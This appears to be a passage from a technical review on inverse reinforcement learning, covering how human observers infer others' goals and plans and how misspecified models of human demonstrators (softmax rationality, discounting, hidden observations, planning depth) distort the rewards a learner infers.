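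A naive hyperbolic discounter would behave as in the first scene and a sophisticated one as in the second, like the two students choosing between home and the library. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and β together. Under their model, the interrupted walk implies that the person is either very erratic or naive. If the person is naive, they must like the café more than the donut shop, or they would not have set out for it, but not much more, or they would have walked on.

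Observers' explanations depended on what they already knew. In the first experiment, 120 people who had watched the person go straight to the café on two earlier trips rated explanations that the researchers supplied. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about temptation. In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the two scenes without any background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the person preferred that donut shop, didn't know about the nearer one or wrongly expected the noodle shop to be open. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest in each scene.

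In the third experiment, fifty people saw someone visit the donut chain twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café, and were asked directly which the person preferred. Observers who only counted visits would have said the donut chain, but 54 percent said the café, and the model gave the café a probability of 59 percent. This result is evidence against simple counting, but its agreement with the model doesn't show that people corrected for temptation, because about half would have chosen the café if everyone had guessed.

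In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) found clearer evidence that observers allow for oversights. They used mazes with notched blocks, similar to those where Ho, Cohen and Griffiths found that people missed shortcuts. A person walks through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. In one maze anyone can reach the pink goal, but in the other two the only way to it is through notches. The person goes to the pink goal once and the yellow goal twice.

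An observer who allows for oversights has to infer the reward function R together with the person's construal, the simplified version of the maze that they plan with. Writing T̃ for the construal's transition probabilities, Bayes' rule becomes

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The answer depends on how common the observer thinks such oversights are. The table gives the odds after all three walks, assuming that both preferences are equally likely beforehand and that people choose the goal they like less 5 percent of the time when both seem reachable.

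| Share of people who overlook notches | Which goal the person prefers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Yellow, by 19 to 1 |
| 1 percent | Yellow, by 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 percent | Pink, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 50 percent | Pink, by 10 to 1 |

Rane and colleagues compared an ordinary IRL model, which assumed that everyone uses the notches, with one that inferred rewards and construals together. The ordinary model inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow. The joint model correctly inferred pink, as did 70 percent of the 100 people who watched the same walks. In three easier scenarios, at least 98 percent of people were right.

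The joint model's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and the ordinary model's at 0.76, but four scenarios are too few for these figures to mean much. The difficult scenario is more informative, but the instructions had told participants that notches are easy to miss and that people always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. Observers without these hints might do worse.

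### What a pause reveals

Observers can also learn from how long someone takes to act. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which a player slides cars around a grid to clear a path for a red car. Participants watched an untouched puzzle while a character named Alex worked on it mentally. The words "Got it!" then appeared, followed by the shortest solution. In one experiment, participants judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. In another, Alex had solved the puzzles before, and participants judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered.

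The researchers' model estimates how much thinking a puzzle requires by searching backwards from the red car, usually starting with the blockage that looks easiest to clear. Each move considered takes 1.8 seconds on average. A puzzle that requires considering five moves should therefore take about 9 seconds, so a 30-second pause suggests that Alex daydreamed for about 21 seconds. A puzzle that requires considering 15 moves should take about 27 seconds, so Alex probably concentrated for almost all of the same pause. If Alex solves the first puzzle in 3 seconds, Alex probably remembered about two thirds of the solution.

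Each experiment had 120 participants and 36 videos. The table shows how well three models' predictions correlated with average judgements.

| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Solver that tries to save effort | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Solver that searches every possibility in order | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Observers seem to expect other people to think efficiently as well as act efficiently. This resembles resource-rational analysis, except that the observer applies it to someone else. Two practice videos had shown participants how fast Alex normally thinks, which everyday observers often don't know about the people they watch.

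Pauses could help a reward learner in the same way. A commuter who takes the back road without slowing down at the junction is more likely to be acting from habit than one who stops to think. To use this clue, the learner would need to know how long the decision should take, as Alex's observers did.

Many participants said they had judged the puzzles by solving them in their heads, which fits the idea that observers rely on their own planning abilities. But Berke and colleagues point out that people can reason about someone who thinks faster than they do or makes different errors, so they can't be assuming that everyone plans as they do.

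### Where observers go wrong

Luck can make bad planning hard to recognise, even for an observer who allows for it. In the earlier maze example, a short-sighted player looked into the small nearby room first. This is the worse plan, but one time in five the exit is there and the player finds it after about four steps. A good planner who goes to the large room first needs about five steps even when the exit is in that room.

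Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, tested whether luck influences observers by having them rate the intelligence of a cartoon mouse searching a maze for food. In an online experiment with 30 people, 19 mostly judged how well the mouse had searched, while the others were influenced by the outcome. On a five-point scale, this second group rated mice that searched well and were lucky 1.54 points higher than mice that searched equally well but were unlucky. When the film stopped before the mouse found the food, they rated good and bad decisions alike.

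In three later experiments, reported in *Plans or Outcomes*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021) also found that people judge others by both their plans and their outcomes. The weight people gave each was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection. The researchers suggest that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise fall back on outcomes. A reward learner that estimated β from such ratings would give lucky demonstrators too much weight and unlucky ones too little.

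Observers also have trouble when there are many possible plans. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, had 47 people watch an agent collect parts on a grid and judge which of four items it was making. The grid held several copies of each part, so the agent could make the same item in many ways.

Suppose the agent has walked eight steps and could finish an orange item in four more or a green one in seven more. From the start, making the orange item took at least eight steps, and making the green one took at least 15. An agent that wanted orange has wasted four steps, and one that wanted green has wasted none. With β = 0.5, an observer who accounts for the wasted steps favours green by 7.4 to 1, while one who compares only the remaining distances favours orange by 4.5 to 1.

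Nakahashi and Yamada model observers as biased towards plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with average judgements, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Unlike the biased model, the full model tended to do worse when the agent had more parts left to collect. Although the researchers had chosen tasks on which the two models disagreed, the result limits the earlier findings about aliens. In those experiments, people noticed that an alien had passed up a gap in a wall, but the gap was in plain view. Observers may miss the better plan in a richer task.

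People differed here too, and full inverse planning predicted some participants better than the biased model did. When Nakahashi and Yamada chose the strength of the bias separately for each person, the biased model's average correlation with individual judgements was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for full inverse planning.

When someone has a false belief, observers also have to keep that person's beliefs separate from their own. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, calculated when this is worth the effort. In their simulations, an item goes into one of three boxes, and an actor may or may not see which. The item may later move without the actor's knowledge. The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will open.

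The observer can keep only a limited summary, Z, of the events, X. The best summary is the one that maximises

I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

where Y is the actor's choice, S is the item's real location and C is the observer's capacity. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. S appears in the formula because the observer already knows where the item is and can use this knowledge at no extra cost.

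In one set of simulations, the actor saw the item go into its box 20 percent of the time, and the item was liable to move 5 percent of the time, so the actor held a false belief in only about 1 trial in 150. An observer with little capacity did best by noting only whether the actor knew where the item was, which Quillien and Taylor-Davies call factive mindreading. This works well when the actor knows the location or has no idea, but when the actor has a false belief, the observer thinks they might open almost any box. Observers with more capacity also tracked what the actor believed, and correctly predicted that an actor with a false belief would open the wrong box.

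The simulations reproduce several errors that other primates make, and they may help explain why adults find it hard to track beliefs during conversation. They do not cover how observers infer goals. If observers save effort in the same way there, they could misjudge a commuter who wrongly thinks the main road jams every other day and so takes the back road. An observer using the factive strategy could recognise that the commuter doesn't know the true odds, but could not represent what the commuter expects instead. Ignorance alone doesn't explain why the commuter takes the back road every day, so the observer might conclude that the commuter likes it.

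### What a reward learner can borrow

Observers expect other people to plan only a limited distance ahead, to miss things and sometimes to give in to temptation, rather than to be noisily rational over the full horizon. A designer can use these expectations as hypotheses when modelling a demonstrator. The experiments also support inferring mistakes and rewards together, since someone who walks to the yellow goal may prefer it or may have overlooked a notch.

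Observers' judgements don't show how often people make each kind of mistake. Alanqary and colleagues' best-fitting planner examines 18 states per search, but they fitted it to judgements about invented agents, so the number describes what observers expect rather than how people plan. In the notched mazes, assuming that 1 percent of people overlook notches leads to the opposite conclusion from assuming that 10 percent do, so the rate has to be estimated from recordings of people doing the task.

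Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their algorithm on real behaviour, using 30 routes from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through a route, it ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time with three gems to choose from, and 73 percent of the time with five words. Both results are well above chance, and the researchers had not fitted the planner to these people. But they did not test a softmax model for comparison, so the results can't show that limited search describes people better than softmax does.

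Human judgements are also a poor standard for checking a reward learner's answers. Evans and colleagues used them for this and said that finding an alternative was a priority for later work. A learner trained to agree with the average observer would probably pick up the observer's weaknesses, including giving people credit for luck and overlooking complicated alternatives. In Rane and colleagues' hardest scenario, 30 percent of observers got the person's preference wrong even after being told exactly what that person might have missed.

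## What a wrong demonstrator model does to the inferred reward

A person comes to the same fork ten times and turns left every time. The left road gives 2 points at once. The right road loses 1 point at once and later gives w points, where w is either 0 or 10. The true value of w is 10, so the right road gives 9 points in total, but the person looks only one step ahead and never considers w. A reward learner is given the ten choices and every reward except w, and it starts with equal probability on the two values of w.

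Suppose the learner assumes full-horizon softmax with β = 1 and no discounting. If w is 0, it compares 2 points with −1 and expects a left turn with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953

If w is 10, it compares 2 points with 9 and expects a left turn with probability

1 / (1 + e⁷) = 0.00091

Ten left turns in a row therefore have a probability of 0.62 if w is 0 and 4 × 10⁻³¹ if w is 10, so the learner favours w = 0 by more than 10³⁰ to 1.

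A learner that assumes one-step planning models the person as comparing 2 points with −1, whatever w is. It expects each left turn with probability 0.953 for both values of w, so the ten turns leave its probability for w = 10 at one half.

A third learner assigns equal probability to the person being either kind of planner. It has four hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one quarter.

| Planner | w | Probability of ten left turns | Posterior probability |
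|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 0 | 0.62 | 1/3 |
| Full horizon | 10 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | almost 0 |
| One step | 0 | 0.62 | 1/3 |
| One step | 10 | 0.62 | 1/3 |

It gives w = 10 a probability of one third.

These beliefs affect which road a machine would choose on the person's behalf. The full-horizon learner picks left, which loses the person 7 points each time. For the third learner, the right road has an expected value of −1 + 10/3 = 2.33 points, just above the left road's 2, so it picks right. It would have picked left if its prior probability that the person plans only one step ahead had been below 43 percent.

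Assuming a noisier person doesn't correct the full-horizon learner's inference. With β = 0.1, the learner still favours w = 0 by about 240 to 1 after ten turns, and further turns increase those odds.

### Explanations that behaviour cannot separate

The full-horizon learner goes wrong because its demonstrator model is misspecified. The one-step learner has the right model but still learns nothing about w, because the person would behave the same way for either value. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and more recordings of the same fork would not resolve it.

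Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no preference, for example. Other ambiguity goes away once a learner has watched the person in enough different tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more stubborn problem, which arises when the learner doesn't know how the person plans. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any behaviour. Someone who always turns left might be

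- a planner that turns left whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that seeks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for turning left
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for turning left.

A learner that prefers simple explanations would probably favour these useless ones over the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that describes the person's real planner and real reward can produce the person's behaviour by applying one to the other, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the true description. The true description is probably a good deal longer than they are, because it has to include the details of human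 bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The same reasoning produces a more dangerous error. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged in every task and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who competently seeks something from one who incompetently avoids it, and a machine that acted on the reversed reward would work against everything the person wants.

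The argument requires a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal reasons for thinking that the true explanation is long, though the sign reversal doesn't depend on that. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want or what counts as sensible planning. Their result doesn't count against learners that already make such assumptions. Both planners in the table above prefer more points to fewer, which is enough to exclude the reversed reward. Huys and colleagues similarly took it for granted in the planning experiments that their volunteers wanted to win pence and not lose them.

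Knowing how the person plans may still not be enough to infer their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a hyperbolic discounter who joins a gym and then goes home instead of exercising, much as the naive student planned to study and then watched television. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would have to infer from a string of unused memberships that the person enjoys buying them.

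A learner with the correct discount function would avoid that mistake. But Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even this learner can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy, no matter how much behaviour it sees. Most of their results apply to tasks that end after a limited number of steps. Their definition of discounting also covers people who, like the person at the fork, count every reward up to a fixed number of steps and ignore the rest.

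### How much error a softmax learner tolerates

No demonstrator model will be exactly right, so the practical question is how fast the inferred reward deteriorates as the model gets worse. Skalse and Abate point out that misspecification is manageable if a mostly accurate model yields a mostly accurate reward, but may be insurmountable if a slight error in the model can ruin the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard demonstrator models still let a learner infer an adequate reward. They assumed that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that, under its own demonstrator model, reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. They compared this reward with the true one by two standards. The lenient standard requires only that both rewards have the same best policies, while the strict standard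 requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

A softmax learner meets the lenient standard if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every situation, even if their choice probabilities aren't exponential in the actions' values. Suppose a person faces three actions worth 10, 9 and 5, takes the best one 90 percent of the time and slips to each of the others 5 percent of the time. With β = 1, the learner infers that the best action is worth ln 18, or about 2.9, points more than each of the others. It identifies the best action correctly but rates the other two as equal, so it would be indifferent between 9 points and 5 if the best action became unavailable. Random slips like those in the gem puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues are therefore fairly harmless as long as the task stays the same as the one demonstrated.

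The person at the fork fails even the lenient test, because their most frequent action is the worse one. Anyone who prefers a worse action in some situation, whether from habit, false belief or oversight, fails it too. An assumption of perfect, noiseless planning does worse than softmax and tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

By the strict standard, the softmax learner is robust to only one error, a wrong value of β, which changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the rankings.

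A demonstrator model can fit behaviour well and still be wrong. Skalse and Abate note that any behaviour which gives every action some probability is the softmax choice for some reward function. A learner that assumes softmax choice and can pick any reward function will therefore fit the behaviour of short-sighted, habitual and mistaken people perfectly. A poor fit can reveal the error only if the designer restricts the candidate rewards. With such a restriction, for example, no fitted reward explains the behaviour of attention-limited demonstrators.

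The learner must also get the discount factor and the transition probabilities right. In the 2022 analysis, any error in either one broke the guarantee, but that analysis classed two reward functions only as equivalent or not equivalent, so it didn't separate small differences from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between reward functions. It removes the parts of each reward function that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scales what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A learner with a wrong discount factor can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close that factor is to the right one. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities.

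This is because large gains and losses can cancel for one person but not for another. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.98 can take a deal that gives 980 points now and takes away 1,000 at the next step. The deal is worth 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so they take it half the time. A learner that is given the immediate gain but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a later loss of about 990, which would make the deal worth 0 at that discount factor. If a machine then uses the inferred loss with the person's real discount factor, it values the deal at about 10 points and chooses it over a certain 9.

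Whether an error in the discount factor matters depends on the rewards. In the deal, an error of one percentage point does damage because the amounts are large and nearly balanced. If only one step in the task carries a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and Abate suggest getting around their negative results by restricting the candidate rewards, but the true reward must remain among the candidates.

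They also prove that no continuous demonstrator model, softmax included, can guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true rewards when the person's behaviour departs only slightly from what the model predicts. But a large distance can mean only a small loss for the person. Suppose there are two actions, and one reward function favours the first by 0.01 points while another favours the second by 0.01. With β = 1, a person would choose the first action 50.25 percent of the time under one and 49.75 percent under the other, so a tiny error in the model could lead the learner to confuse the two. The distance between them is 1 because they rank the actions in opposite orders, yet a machine that acted on the wrong one would lose the person only 0.01 points per choice.

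### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured error in the demonstrator model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed choice probabilities, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

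Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case theorem. In any task with continuous actions, and for any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, and whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by adding a strong attraction to exactly the recorded actions, within bands so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly changes. In one example, the attraction multiplies the probability of a band by a billion, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. A learner whose model leaves out the attraction has no reason to infer such a low value. Few real people will have attractions that happen to coincide with the recorded actions.

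For better-behaved demonstrators, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average runs over the situations the person actually visits. The constant c describes how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward parameters change, and it must be above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that an action which loses its appeal as a parameter rises can't regain it as the parameter rises further. The theorem also assumes that one reward function fits the data best.

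When these conditions hold, bringing the model closer to the person's behaviour lowers the upper limit on the reward error. They don't hold for the person at the fork, whose choices don't change with w at all. There is then no curvature and no positive c, and both values of w fit equally well under the true planner. The limit therefore applies to a short-sighted person only if they still give some weight to the reward in question.

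Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the model assumes a discount factor γ and the person's is γ\*, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

With four actions, rewards of up to 1 point, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.9, the formula gives a bound of 720. The divergence in such a task can't exceed about 200 anyway, so the formula doesn't help us decide whether a particular model is good enough.

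Their simulations are more encouraging than the formula. In small grid worlds where 30 percent of moves went astray, they simulated people who underestimated this risk or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrator model diverged from the simulated behaviour. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates improved as the researchers moved its demonstrator model in stages from near-perfect play to the imitation of the players.

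This is an easy test for the hopeful view. The learner had to infer a single number, and the sequence of models ended with one trained on the demonstrators. A designer who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that the change moves it towards such a model. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure reward error, because two reward functions can have very similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders.

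### Why overestimating β does harm

The theorem that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards assumes unlimited data and a learner that is free to shrink or stretch the rewards. Neither condition held in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that overestimating β can have "dire effects". They gave their learner a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions and five pieces of feedback.

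The fork shows what happens when a learner can't rescale the payoffs. Suppose the person is now a full-horizon softmax planner with β = 0.1, and w is still 10. They turn right about two thirds of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 multiplies the odds of w = 10 by 21 for each right turn, and the odds of w = 0 by about 1,050 for each left turn. After two right turns and one left, it favours w = 0 by 2.4 to 1, and more data in the same proportions will make it more confident. If it could shrink all the payoffs to a tenth of their true size, it could predict the person's behaviour exactly. But w can only be 0 or 10 and the other payoffs are fixed, so it can explain so many left turns only by w = 0.

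The opposite error, assuming too low a β, does less damage here. If the person's real β is 1 and the learner assumes 0.1, ten right turns favour w = 10 by about 90 to 1. The correct β would give odds of over 10¹³ to 1, so the learner still infers the correct w, but with much less confidence than it could have.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an inequality. If a person's choice scores L points less than the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βL). For a 5-point mistake, this limit is 0.7 percent when the learner assumes β = 1, and 37 percent when it assumes 0.2. With a high β, a single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the true reward. They recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. Even when the person is optimal, the true reward doesn't always have the highest likelihood, because a reward function with wider gaps between the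 options makes the best choice more probable. Their proof that it always does, whatever β the learner assumes, therefore doesn't hold in general.

A learner can also estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving simulated people four known reward functions to pursue and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. When the feedback was very noisy, a learner using this estimate did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

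Fitting β also improved the inferred rewards for some people who weren't noisily rational at all, namely short-sighted people and people who cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. The fork example shows why. If β were first fitted to the one-step planner's choices, with w known to be 10, the data would all be left turns. Full-horizon softmax gives a left turn a probability below one half for every β above zero, so the best-fitting β would be 0. The person's later choices would then have no effect on the inferred reward, and the probability that w = 10 would stay at one half, as it does for the one-step learner. Fitting β would prevent the false conclusion about w without identifying how the person plans.

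But it also ignores informative choices. In the simulations, a learner that knew the real bias often did far better than one with a fitted β. For optimistic people, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, fitting β brought no improvement. The best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't carry over. For extremely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted value did carry over and softmax described their choices well. The learner still did worse than one that knew the bias, because almost every candidate reward explained those choices equally well.

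In a test with real feedback, seven people found it hard to give demonstrations, because the controls made the figure slip, but easy to say which of two routes was better. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from their demonstrations but made no difference to those inferred from their comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that β affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. Demonstrations are most informative when people are nearly rational, but comparisons are more informative when people are very noisy, because a well-chosen pair of routes leaves out the many uninformative things a person might do in a demonstration. A learner that overestimates how rational people are may therefore keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative, and may also misinterpret the demonstrations it gets.

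### Biases that reveal more than perfect planning

A bias that the learner knows about can make behaviour more informative, even the short-sightedness that hid a distant reward in the original fork. Suppose left now gives u points immediately, where u is either 1 or 3, and right gives 2 points immediately and 10 later. A perfect planner turns right in both cases, so its choice reveals nothing about u. A noiseless one-step planner turns left if u is 3 and right if u is 1, so the learner can infer u from a single turn.

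Random error can also help in inferring the reward, because a softmax chooser makes fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value. A perfect planner makes no mistakes, so its choices don't reveal the size of the difference.

In 2021, *Human irrationality* tested how biases affect reward inference, using simulated people in 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew each person's bias and its exact strength. Given enough data and a bias of the right strength, it identified the reward better from biased people than from perfect planners, for every type of bias except a distorted response to gains and losses. Moderately optimistic people were the most informative. The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where differences in speed preference changed how short-sighted drivers behaved but not how far-sighted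 ones did.

When the learner treated the same biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In the opening example, which is an extreme case, the full-horizon learner gave the true value of w a probability of one half before the ten turns and less than one in 10³⁰ after them. In the simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength slightly wrong could still do better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

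That last finding matters most in practice, since nobody will know the exact strength of a real person's bias. But the simulated people had one bias each, from a list the learner already had. Real people plan to a limited depth, overlook things and follow habits at once, and it is much harder to show that a learner has the right type of bias for them.

### When the missing piece is in the log

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and relied mostly on simulated people in small tasks. Hong et al. and Ghosal et al. together recorded only 17 real demonstrators. More recent work uses larger behavioural records, which raise a different problem because the person may have seen something that the records leave out.

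*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. Suppose a quarter of patients have low blood pressure. If the log leaves out blood pressure, patients who look alike in it receive B three times as often as A. A softmax reward learner with β = 1 then infers that B is better by ln 3, or about 1.1 points, and that the doctors make mistakes with a quarter of patients, although they make none. A machine that acted on the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the quarter who need A.

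In the economists' derivation of softmax that Rawat and Rust describe, the person also sees something the researcher can't, but those hidden payoffs are independent over time. A patient whose blood pressure is low this hour, however, will probably have low pressure in the next, so the log contains a run of apparent errors with one patient and none with another, similar to the pattern a habit would produce.

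Benac and colleagues propose a way to measure how much information might be missing. Their method first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recorded decisions. It then holds that function fixed and, for each patient's record, finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the decisions look optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much hidden information would be needed to justify the doctors' decisions.

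In a simulated navigation task, a hidden signal determined whether travellers went left or right at one point. Ordinary IRL predicted nearly all their moves elsewhere but only 67.9 percent around that point, and the adjustments raised the latter figure to 99.6 percent. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 when two independent signals governed two turns.

The researchers then used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, with hourly decisions about drugs and fluids. Ordinary IRL matched 63 percent of the decisions when it had all the recorded variables, and the adjustments raised this to 89 percent. That gain isn't impressive by itself, because the method could adjust 120 numbers for each patient's stay. The size of the adjustments is more informative. The average grew from 5.6 to 13.7 when the researchers hid everything except the time, and was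 still 13.6 when they restored only variables that predict treatment poorly. The average adjustment therefore seems to depend on information that matters for the decision, not just on the number of recorded variables.

Benac and colleagues' method can't show that the doctors were right, because it assumes that they decided nearly optimally. It therefore also counts a doctor's habit or misjudgement as missing information. Recording who made each decision would help to separate the two, since a habit should recur across a doctor's patients, while an unrecorded symptom should affect the decisions of different doctors treating the same patient.

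### Choosing tasks that tell explanations apart

A learner that can't separate two explanations in one task may be able to do so in another. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which versions of a task to watch. Earlier theory had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different versions can resolve the usual ambiguity about a softmax planner's reward. Their algorithm first tries each version in turn, then keeps requesting the one that should reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods.

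They also prove that, when the demonstrator fits the model, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available versions falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds. The proof assumes a full-horizon softmax planner with a known β, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the demonstrator departs from these assumptions, the bound on the loss includes an extra error term proportional to the reward the demonstrator loses. The person at the fork loses 7 of a possible 9 points, so for them this term could be much larger than the rest of the bound.

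An algorithm built on the wrong planner could also choose unhelpful tasks, such as versions that differ only beyond the person's horizon. A better version of the fork would have the right road give w immediately. Both kinds of planner would then take w into account, and with w = 10 both would turn right 99.9 percent of the time. If the learner that was unsure between the planners sees one such right turn after the ten left turns at the original fork, its probability for w = 10 rises from one third to 91 percent, and its probability that the person plans only one step ahead rises from two thirds to 96 percent.

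## Demonstrator models that build in human planning limits

In the fork example, the learner that was unsure of the person's planning method could reach the right answer because, unlike a standard softmax learner, it had a one-step planner among its candidates. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, called for demonstrator models that are personal, contextual and dynamic, since people differ from one another, respond to their surroundings, and change as they learn or get tired. They also noted that researchers had kept to simpler models mainly because richer ones make learning harder.

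Most proposed models relax one part of the softmax assumption and keep the rest. Some vary the planning depth, while others allow for habits or for things the person overlooked. A better model should predict people's actions more accurately, but for reward learning it should also lead to inferred rewards that are closer to what people want. Better predictions don't guarantee better inferred rewards, and the studies of planning depth mostly measured only prediction.

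### Planning depth that varies with the situation

SC-AIRL, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, allows the same person to look two steps ahead in one situation and ten in another. It builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that tries to act like the people in the recordings. The other is a discriminator that tries to tell recorded actions from the policy's actions. The discriminator gives each action a score f. If the policy takes that action with probability π, the discriminator estimates the chance that it came from a recording as

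exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

The score also serves as the reward. An action scores higher if people take it more often than the policy does, so the policy learns to take it more often.

SC-AIRL replaces the single policy with several:

1. The researchers choose a set of depths for the task.
2. For each depth h, the program trains a separate policy. This policy adds up the next h rewards explicitly and uses a learned estimate, called a critic, for the value of everything after that. All the policies share one reward function.
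3. The discriminator compares the recordings with an even mixture of these policies and adjusts the shared reward.
4. The program then freezes the reward and the policies, and fits a "router" that gives each depth a probability in each situation. It chooses the probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely.

The finished model predicts an action with probability

P(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) π_h(a|s)

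where p(h|s) comes from the router. If the two-step policy would step into the road 20 percent of the time and the ten-step policy 80 percent, a router that gives the two-step policy a weight of 0.75 predicts 35 percent.

The two-step policy uses a critic to estimate later rewards, much like the "plan-until-habit" model of Keramati and colleagues, whereas the person at the fork ignored those rewards altogether. The order of training also limits the method's use for reward learning. The router is trained after the reward, so foresight that varies with the situation does not affect the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues tried training the router and the reward together, but the result imitated people less well.

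The researchers tested SC-AIRL on recordings from two games. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a road through traffic, scoring for progress and losing points for collisions. In the other, 47 participants drove on a three-lane highway and scored more at higher speeds. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrians and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the drivers. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of moments at which a model's most probable action was the one the person took. All the moments came from road layouts or traffic scenarios not used in training.

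| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth throughout | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For pedestrians, a single planning depth produced more than half of the improvement over standard AIRL. Letting depth vary with the situation added 0.030 for pedestrians and 0.043 for drivers. The single-depth version also dropped a term that standard AIRL adds to the reward, so the shorter horizon may not explain all of its gain.

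Plain imitation, which trains a network to predict recorded actions without inferring any reward, did better in both games. On the highway, even a simple rule based on the time to a collision scored 0.794. SC-AIRL did better than imitation when the models played whole episodes themselves. Its success rate differed from each pedestrian's by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.190 for imitation. For clearing the highway, the average differences were 0.119 for SC-AIRL and 0.141 for imitation.

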